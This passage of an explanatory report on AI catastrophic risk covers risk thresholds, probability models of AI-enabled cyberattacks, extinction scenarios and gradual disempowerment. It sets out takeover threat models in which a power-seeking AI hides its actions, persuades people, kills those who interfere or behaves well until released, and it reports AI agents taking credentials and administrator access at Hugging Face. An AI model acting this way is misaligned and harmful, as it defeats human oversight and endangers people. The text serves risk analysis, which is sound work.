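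Few people would accept that conclusion about an event that kills a million people. The mistake is to apply a rule meant for people exposed to one plant to a disaster that could strike anywhere. Spreading the deaths across the world makes each person's risk look small without reducing the number of deaths. The invented line on the F/N diagram is based on total deaths instead, and 2.1% a year is about 200,000 times the chance it permits.

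The comparison with aviation depends just as much on the units. Spread over the hours in a year, 2.1% is about 2.4 chances in a million per hour, roughly 2,400 times the aviation limit. But that limit applies to each hour an aircraft flies, and thousands of aircraft fly at once. If the world's airlines flew 50 million hours a year, the limit would allow 0.05 of these failures a year, or one every 20 years. An event with a 2.1% annual chance happens on average about once every 48 years, so AI seems safer than aviation by this measure.

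The comparison reverses again when deaths are counted. If each aircraft failure killed 200 people, one failure every 20 years would kill an average of ten people a year. A 2.1% annual chance of a million deaths works out to an average of 21,000 deaths a year, or 2,100 if the experts' estimate were ten times too high.

The MIT team's claim that a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable is reasonable if catastrophe means a million deaths. The claim is much less clearly reasonable if catastrophe means a $100 billion loss, about a thousandth of annual world output. Ordinary recessions can cost more, and governments do not shut down banking to prevent them. Because the Delphi figures combine both kinds of catastrophe, a regulator cannot tell how much of the 10% to compare with limits on deaths.

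Even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle where to set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets it has to weigh possible harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty about all of these. A model that speeds up the search for new medicines might justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk, so a threshold can be unfair even if the total benefits outweigh the total harms.

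### Building an estimate from its parts

Researchers can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, instead of asking experts for the chance of the whole catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. One is scenario-based estimation, which researchers at the non-profit SaferAI developed. The modeller chooses representative scenarios, such as one kind of criminal attacking one kind of target, and estimates how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

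Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to disable company networks. To succeed, they have to get into a network, reach its main systems and prevent the owner from restoring them. Judging by records from before AI, each step works 40% of the time. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so an average of 6.4 attacks succeed each year. If each successful attack does $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $64 million a year.

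Experts then review a new AI model's results on hacking tests and judge that, with its help, each step would work 50% of the time. The chance of completing all three rises to 12.5%, and the expected loss to $125 million. The small improvement at each step almost doubles the expected loss, and the increase of $61 million a year is the model's uplift.

The SaferAI method uses ranges instead of single values. An expert might say that a step works between 30% and 70% of the time, with 50% the most likely. A computer picks a random value from the range for each step, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this many times. The results show how uncertain the final figure is. For its model of cyberattacks, the SaferAI team asked human experts and AI models acting as experts to translate scores on two hacking tests into chances of success. The team found that AI increased the risk across different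 types of attack, in some cases by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or making it easier for novices to start.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that the steps are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on the items that influence it.

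In the example, the modeller could add an item for the AI model's general hacking skill. Suppose the skill is equally likely to be high or low, and that each step works 80% of the time if it is high and 20% if it is low. The average for each step is still 50%. But the chance of completing all three is 51.2% if the skill is high and 0.8% if it is low, which averages 26%. This is more than twice the 12.5% from the simpler calculation, and it raises the expected loss to $260 million. An actual loss close to $260 million is unlikely, however, because there would be either about 51 successful attacks a year or about one.

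A Bayesian network can also be updated with new evidence. If the AI model completes the first step in a single realistic trial, the chance that its skill is high rises from 50% to 80%, because a highly skilled model is four times as likely to succeed as a less skilled one. The estimated chance of completing a whole attack then rises from 26% to about 41%. Some of the same researchers have proposed using such networks to decide when an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold, which would trigger a pause or an audit. Their design also includes defences, so the estimate can fall when companies improve their security.

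This flexibility makes the probabilities hard to estimate, because an item with ten yes-or-no influences needs up to 1,024 of them (2¹⁰), and most will have little or no data behind them. A standard network also cannot represent loops, such as attackers changing their methods in response to defenders, who then respond again. Scenario-based models often have a similar problem, because they describe one attack against a fixed defence. They may also leave out many scenarios, so their totals are often best read as lower limits on the risk.

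Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models together, as climate scientists do. If models with different assumptions give similar results, researchers have more reason to trust them, and if the results differ, they can look for the assumption responsible. But agreement is reassuring only if the models don't all share the same error. This is a particular worry when AI models replace human experts. Systems trained on similar text may have the same errors, and a capable one might even give misleading answers about the dangers of systems like itself.

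### Are the numbers worth having?

The essay in Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of attempts to put a probability on AI doom. Its authors spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe, and learned to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims". They expect new risks to look more like old ones than either alarmed experts or their critics admit.

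Multiplying the estimated chances of each step towards a catastrophe compounds the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, and experts agree only that each has between a 30% and a 60% chance of occurring. The chance of all six occurring could be anywhere from 0.07% to 4.7%, a 64-fold difference. A report that used the middle of each range would give 0.8%, and readers might not learn how uncertain the experts were. Adding equally uncertain steps would make the analysis look more thorough but increase the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates.

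Researchers also cannot test these models properly. An insurer can check a flood model against decades of flood records, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to prevent the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, a trial of novice hackers could show whether AI helps them as much as the modeller assumed. This would improve the estimate for one step, but would not show whether the modeller had left out the most important scenario.

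Koessler and colleagues add that numerical limits can tempt companies to manipulate their estimates. If a company may accept a 1% risk and its first estimate is 2%, it can comply by lowering its estimate for one step from 40% to 20%. An outsider would find it hard to prove that 20% was wrong. A capability threshold is harder to evade this way because someone else can run the same test on the same model.

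Their main reply to the objections is that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it. Any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that a criminal acquires a biological weapon. A capability threshold implies a number of this kind, because whoever set it judged the danger tolerable below that level of ability and too great above it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard does too.

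Companies that don't state how much risk they tolerate can make inconsistent decisions. A company might hold back a model likely to cause $50 million of cybercrime a year but release one likely to cause $500 million of fraud, because different teams set the two thresholds. Even rough dollar estimates of both risks would expose the difference.

This reply shows that companies already accept risks, but not that anyone can measure them. A landlord who lets a house accepts some risk of fire, but inventing a probability for it would not make the tenants safer. Someone who says "I don't know" may be describing the evidence more accurately than someone who says 2%. The strongest reason to make an estimate is that the company must then list its assumptions, which others can dispute one at a time.

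Some conclusions also hold even when the probabilities are very uncertain. In the six-step example, a safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves the chance of the catastrophe, whether that was 0.07% or 4.7%. Whatever the total risk, this safeguard is clearly better than one that reduces the chance of a different step by only a tenth. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that models with different estimates of the damage may still show that the same measures would reduce it most.

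Setting a risk threshold is harder because it depends on the total risk. It also calls for cautious estimates of how bad the risk could be, but models that cover only some scenarios tend to give lower bounds on the risk. A result below the threshold may therefore mean only that the modeller overlooked something, while a result above it is more informative because adding the missing scenarios would usually raise the total further.

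Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. It can also consider direct estimates of risk, but should not let them determine the decision until they are more reliable. They want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, although they believe regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

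## Could a single attack or accident end in human extinction?

A catastrophe that killed a million people, the Delphi study's threshold, would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Extinction would require an event that also reached submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone with years of stored food. Such an event would be a decisive route to existential catastrophe, as opposed to an accumulation of smaller harms. It would have to start, spread worldwide and then kill the survivors, and people might stop it at any of these stages.

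### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) matches each stage of a catastrophe with a layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild.

They calculate the chance that a given risk causes extinction as *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe occurs, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. If these chances over a century were 10%, 5% and 2%, the chance of extinction would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01%.

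The chance of extinction rises quickly if one cause weakens all three layers. A war between major powers might distract the officials who watch for dangerous experiments, stop governments from sharing information about an outbreak, and use up the food that survivors would need. If the war doubled each layer's chance of failing, extinction would be eight times as likely, at 0.08%, and if it tripled each one, extinction would be 27 times as likely, at 0.27%.

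Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors and say they need not be able to kill everyone themselves. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The attack did not directly cause the collision, but it removed a defence against one, because the congestion blocked the separate route that aircraft normally took to the runway.

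A danger can also weaken the response to it by spreading very fast, by making it harder for people to cooperate, or by going unrecognised. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The damage stayed small, but if it had doubled every day, a response that began nine days late would have faced 512 times as much.

Surviving a catastrophe as it spreads and surviving its aftermath are separate problems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways a global catastrophe could cause human extinction.

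| Type | How it causes extinction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is present everywhere that people could live | A deadly burst of gamma rays from space |
| Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A pandemic that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear |
| Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | An AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | An asteroid's dust prevents farming for many years |
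| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |

They dismiss the possibility that another kind of catastrophe might reach everyone by chance, because that would take extraordinary bad luck. So for most disasters, however bad, the last stage is the hardest.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, describes working with an engineer and a mathematician there to find out how AI could get through this last stage. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation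 as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if a system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it could not target everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The resulting ash would also fall short of the amount that followed the dinosaurs' meteor.
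- **An engineered pandemic.** The team considered this a plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate global warming.** Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, if only near the poles. Gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI system would have to arrange the production of a few hundred million tonnes of them without anyone stopping it.

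The team was less certain about the last two scenarios than this summary suggests. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report, in which the team could not determine whether the pandemic scenario was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. The report calls the warming scenario a "true extinction threat" but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The gases would be just as deadly if people made them without AI, so this scenario is better evidence that extinction is physically possible than that AI makes it more likely.

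Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- The objective of causing it.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, but he reports that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, however, give an example in which a false alarm starts a nuclear war and nobody survives the resulting nuclear winter. They use it to illustrate their categories and do not estimate how likely it is. If RAND is right about nuclear winter, such an accident could kill billions of people but would not cause extinction, because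 nothing would pursue the survivors. But the three scenarios can't cover every possible accident, particularly accidents involving technologies whose dangers nobody has yet recognised.

The RAND study also does not estimate the most important probabilities: how likely an AI system is to acquire each of the four requirements, and how likely it is to succeed if it has them. The team doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction help policymakers, and gave their verdicts in words. They did not analyse combinations of threats in as much detail as single threats, although The Sociable quotes their warning that a capable attacker might use several methods together. For example, a disease that spared 800,000 people would not cause extinction by itself, but if something else then killed 99.9% of those survivors, only 800 would remain, fewer than the few thousand Vermeer mentions.

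### Would the attacker keep going?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The two differ most in what happens after the first attack. A human attacker usually wants to survive, or at least wants some group or cause to. Even someone who wanted everyone dead would depend on the same food, electricity and transport as the victims, and would struggle to continue the attack once these failed. Extinction through misuse would therefore probably need a weapon that kept killing without its maker's help.

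*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts losing control of a capable AI system with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist containment. An AI system that sought power might do both, and might adapt as people changed their plans.

This difference can matter more than how often attacks begin. Suppose AI made misuse so easy that a catastrophe of this kind was certain, but it still had only a 5% chance of becoming global and, if it did, a 2% chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction would be 0.1%. Now suppose a misaligned system has only a 1% chance of starting a catastrophe, but if it does, a 30% chance of making it global and then a 50% chance of defeating the survivors. The chance of extinction would be 0.15%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone could expect far more harm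 from misuse and still consider misalignment the greater extinction risk.

One good reason to doubt that an AI system would keep going is that it would need electricity, spare parts and working data centres, most of which would fail if the people who run them died. According to the RAND report, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Unless the system first had robots that could replace those people, it would be destroying its own means of survival.

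The other reason is that a system that killed people to stop them from interfering would have little motive to hunt down a few thousand foragers who could not interfere. It might still destroy them as a side effect, for instance by changing the environment for its own purposes. If it ignored them, humanity would survive but would have lost control of its future, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

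Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that RAND overestimates the difficulty of causing extinction because it imagines a quick attack. An AI system with permanent control would have no need to hurry and could make people do much of the work themselves, as some governments have done in past genocides. This weakens the argument that people in remote places would survive, because the system could eventually find them if it had centuries to search. But the reply assumes that people have already lost control for good, which is the step that most needs explaining. That loss would itself be an existential catastrophe, even before any killing began.

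### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tries to explain how that loss of control could happen. He starts from the claim that many different goals are easier to achieve with more power. A system working on almost any large task can do more with money, computers and access to other people's systems, and it can do nothing if someone switches it off. It could therefore seek power without hating people or valuing power for its own sake.

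He sets out an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
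3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved a little like the systems in the fourth premise. They acquired credentials and administrator access because these helped with their goal. But that goal was narrow, and they pursued it for a few days. They caused far less than $1 trillion of damage and did not try to gain lasting power over anyone.

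*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can check against evidence, and adds one condition, that some systems have situational awareness. This condition matters for the third and fourth premises because a system that knew it was still in training might behave well until its developer released it.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Modest increases in each probability can produce a change of that size. For example, six premises with a probability of 61% each give about 5%, and six at 68% each give about 10%.

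The main objection to this method is that a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. People tend to judge each step without assuming that the previous ones are true. For example, a reader might give the fourth premise a probability of 30% because they think developers would surely notice a power-seeking system before releasing it. But the earlier premises already assume that safe systems are much harder to build and that dangerous ones look attractive. Under those assumptions, 70% might be more reasonable, and that change alone would more than double the final estimate.

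The product also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Even if the second premise were false and most companies had little reason to build such systems, a single reckless developer might still build one. But multiplication can also produce too high an estimate, because a vivid story can make each step seem more probable than it is, and someone who already finds the conclusion plausible may overestimate every step. Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and includes an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments. The premises are more useful than the total because readers can use them to see which evidence should change it. For example, reliable tests for hidden power-seeking would lower the probability of the fourth premise but have little effect on the first.

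Carlsmith's figure estimates the risk that people permanently lose power, not the risk of extinction from a single event. The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of power-seeking by any number of systems, which might happen through many separate failures, and people could survive the loss of power.

### How often do forecasters expect catastrophe to become extinction?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity) and of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives each group's median estimates for all causes combined. The separate figures for AI are less certain because they come from a secondary source, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The last column of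 the table divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe.

| Group and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Experts, AI | 12% | 3.9% | 33% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.31% | 0.38% | 16% |

Other accounts of the tournament give the experts' figure for extinction from AI as 3%, which would lower their implied chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction from a third to a quarter. On either figure, the two groups disagree mainly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen. The experts thought a catastrophe was about five times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought it only about one and a half to two times as likely that a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

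The implied chances are rough because each is calculated from two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe chances of 4%, 20% and 30%, and extinction chances of 2%, 1% and 6%. The medians are 20% and 2%, which imply that one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction. But the forecasters' own answers imply one in two, one in 20 and one in five, respectively.

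Even a one-in-six chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction is high if the catastrophe resembles an ordinary disaster, since one that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than 7 billion people alive. The figure makes more sense if forecasters were imagining an AI system that could pursue survivors. In that case, the estimates depend on a disputed judgement about whether the system would keep pursuing them.

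There are other reasons to be cautious about the tournament's estimates. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. Roughly half of the experts dropped out. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested whether it did.

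The forecasters' records can't show which group to believe either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up on the questions that have since been settled, found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk.

The tournament took place before the release of GPT-4 and the incidents of 2026, and more recent warnings are mostly less precise. In September 2026, Axios reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. The statement shows that these researchers are worried, but "non-zero" could mean even one in a billion, so it is unclear how their estimates compare with the tournament's.

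### Could a collapse be permanent?

If a catastrophe killed most people and destroyed the systems that supply food, water and power, the survivors might still die out or never rebuild. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation if it caused civilisation to collapse.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
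|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The survivors would have a "grace period" in which leftover food and goods would keep some of them alive while they learned to farm. She acknowledges that learning might be hard. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there. But at least a billion people today are subsistence farmers, and she expects tens of millions of them to have the skills and resources they would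 need.

Rodriguez's strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the chance that all die out rises to 45%, although she doubts that groups this large would be so likely to fail.

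This calculation depends on each group's survival being independent of the others'. A drought in one valley would not affect people on another continent, but a long global winter could starve many groups at once. If there were a 10% chance of a condition that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez recognises that correlation between the groups' fates would raise her figures. An AI system that deliberately searched for survivors would be an extreme case of such correlation, because the same attacker would threaten every group. Her results are therefore reassuring about a disaster that ends, but much less so about one that continues to threaten survivors.

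Humanity could survive a catastrophe for a generation and still not recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a civilisation might collapse, fail to regain some crucial ability, and die out much later in a disaster that a more advanced society could have prevented. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, concluded that survivors could industrialise again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time. They might have less access to natural resources and would have to relearn a great deal, but they would have the advantage of knowing that industry was possible. The work is now labelled "outdated research", so its conclusion is tentative.

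A slow recovery would be dangerous mainly because survivors could die out before they finished rebuilding. If they faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each century, taking 1,000 years to rebuild would expose them to a total risk of about 1%. Taking 10,000 years would raise it to about 9.5%. Preserving seeds, tools and technical manuals might speed up rebuilding after a war or a pandemic, but it could do little for people still under attack from the AI system that caused the collapse.

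## Can smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. This route is slower than a decisive catastrophe, which requires one event large enough, or one attacker persistent enough, to defeat every defence. If she is right, some of today's fraud, surveillance and job losses may be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

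### How harms could spread

Kasirzadeh calls her idea the accumulative hypothesis. She explains it with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A harm begins with a small disturbance, such as an error by one trading program. The disturbance spreads when other programs respond to the error, and it grows when their responses cause further errors or feed back to the first program. If this pushes the market past a critical threshold, the market changes abruptly.

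She applies the same reasoning to economic, political and military systems. Automation could put people out of work while most of the gains go to those who can already afford to adapt. A government might expand AI surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, which would weaken democratic institutions. Military uses of AI could affect relations between countries, which would influence what kinds of AI they develop.

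None of these harms threatens humanity by itself, but together they could reduce society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and return to normal. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is tiny but the total can do lasting damage. The comparison works only for harms from AI that last, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Some harms can be reversed, since a bank can repay a fraud victim and a hacked company can repair its systems.

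The accumulative and decisive routes to existential catastrophe are more similar than their names suggest. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and presents her accumulative hypothesis as an alternative, but her route also ends with a triggering event that causes the final collapse. The routes differ in how much the trigger contributes to the catastrophe compared with the years of damage before it.

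### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals break into household devices, and the world economy has split into two hostile blocs.

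An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause financial markets to crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario illustrates the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it, because Kasirzadeh chose the events and how they would interact. She acknowledges that researchers still need computer simulations to substantiate the hypothesis, and she argues only that there is no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive route.

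The trigger is also a poor choice. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but an attack that leaves billions without electricity would be a disaster for a healthy one too. A better illustration would apply the same small shock to two worlds, one with the accumulated damage and one without, and explain why only the first collapses.

### When does damage accumulate?

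The hypothesis depends on society not fully recovering between disruptions. As a toy example, suppose that society's resilience starts at 100 points, each disruption removes 5, and society regains 3 before the next one. It loses 2 points each time, so after 41 disruptions and recoveries it has 100 − (41 × 2), or 18 points. A 20-point shock, which society could easily have survived at the start, would now exceed its remaining resilience.

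If society regained all 5 points after each disruption, its resilience would always return to 100, so harms can be frequent and serious without accumulating. The table shows that the result also depends on whether recovery gets easier or harder as damage mounts.

| What society regains after each disruption | What happens to its resilience | Can it absorb a shock of 20 after 41 disruptions? |
|---|---|---|
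| 5 points | Returns to 100 every time | Yes |
| 3 points | Falls steadily to 18 | No |
| A tenth of everything it has lost so far | Falls quickly at first, then levels off at about 55 | Yes |
| 3% of the resilience it has left | Falls faster and faster, and drops below 20 after 26 disruptions | No |

The third row represents a society that reacts more strongly as things get worse, for example because angry voters demand new laws. It never recovers completely, but it doesn't collapse. The last row represents a society that gradually loses the means to repair itself, because the damage reaches the courts, newspapers and emergency services that would organise the repairs. Kasirzadeh expects something like the last row, since she thinks the ability to self-correct declines as harms build up.

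A single number can't capture a society's resilience, because resilience to one kind of shock may not help with another. Backup generators in hospitals don't protect a country from a banking crisis, and a society may become stronger in one respect while it weakens in another. The calculation also shows only when a shock would overwhelm society, not whether society could rebuild afterwards, which determines whether the catastrophe is existential.

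### Making other dangers worse

Smaller harms from AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that starts with something else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI does not need to match human abilities to increase existential risks from other sources, and that even the systems of 2022 could do so.

They trace several routes:

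- **Nuclear war.** A race between countries to develop AI could raise tensions and make a nuclear first strike more likely.
- **Pandemics.** Social media algorithms that promote false claims could lead people to refuse vaccines or ignore quarantines.
- **Climate change.** The same algorithms could prevent the public from agreeing on the danger or on what to do about it. Training and running AI models also uses a great deal of energy.
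- **More advanced AI.** A race could encourage developers to neglect safety, and the habit might continue until they build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

An AI race could weaken the response to all these dangers by diverting money and political attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that AI surveillance might help create a lasting, repressive dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

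These routes are more specific than Kasirzadeh's, and some of their early steps have already occurred, such as the spread of false claims about vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a route can exist and still add little risk. If there were a 1% chance of an existential pandemic this century, and online falsehoods raised that chance by a tenth, it would become 1.1%. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate the size of any effect. They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits and did not try to find the net effect, so their paper shows how AI could increase other existential risks, but not whether it has increased them overall.

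### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an existential catastrophe that could happen slowly and without a collapse. The economy could grow and public services could improve while people lost their influence over both.

Kulveit and colleagues say institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and skilled labour has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders do not care about them. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it would weaken if AI systems did the work instead.

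Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to serve them. Competition would speed up the change, because a firm that waited for a person to approve each decision would lose business to one that did not. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make people easier to replace.

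Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would not have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. The institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter as much as where the money comes from.

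Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losing influence in one of these systems makes it harder to keep in the others. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, for example, citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax.

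Disempowerment by AI can be relative or absolute. Suppose people's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 10,000, with AI systems controlling the rest. People would be twice as rich, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 100% to 2%. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems use so much land and energy that people can no longer afford food or shelter.

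Only the absolute form threatens people's survival. But Kulveit and colleagues also count the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources. As with Bostrom's permanent stagnation, someone who cares mainly about how well people live might not call this loss a catastrophe.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps a version of this route in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after release, in how society uses AI and provides for people's needs. Even a model that follows every instruction could contribute to the problem.

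### Would the owners lose power too?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could copy them so cheaply that competition would push wages down to little more than the systems' running costs.

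Governments could also tax the systems' earnings. If AI systems earned 80% of all income and a government took half of that for its citizens, people would receive the remaining 20% plus another 40%, or 60%. The notes therefore predict that economic power would become concentrated among a few people but not pass to AI systems.

The notes make a similar argument about politics. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries. If their AI systems were truthful, these people could ask whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. The notes guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is one person's estimate after a couple of days with the paper, but the argument behind it seriously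 challenges the claim that *all* of humanity would lose power.

The objection mainly changes who would be in control. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because humanity might still lose its potential in Ord's sense if a few people held permanent power over everyone else.

Owning something also doesn't guarantee control over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Neither example closely matches losing power to AI, because in both cases power passed to other people. Kings also resisted the change, and Parliament had to fight a civil war against Charles I, whom it then executed.

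*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that readers often follow the argument about jobs but avoid its implications for governments and culture. This is relevant to the notes, which consider the economy, culture and the state one at a time. According to the notes, people who keep their money will keep their cultural influence because they will decide what to buy. But if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, the systems may change what people want, and some owners might then hand over control willingly.

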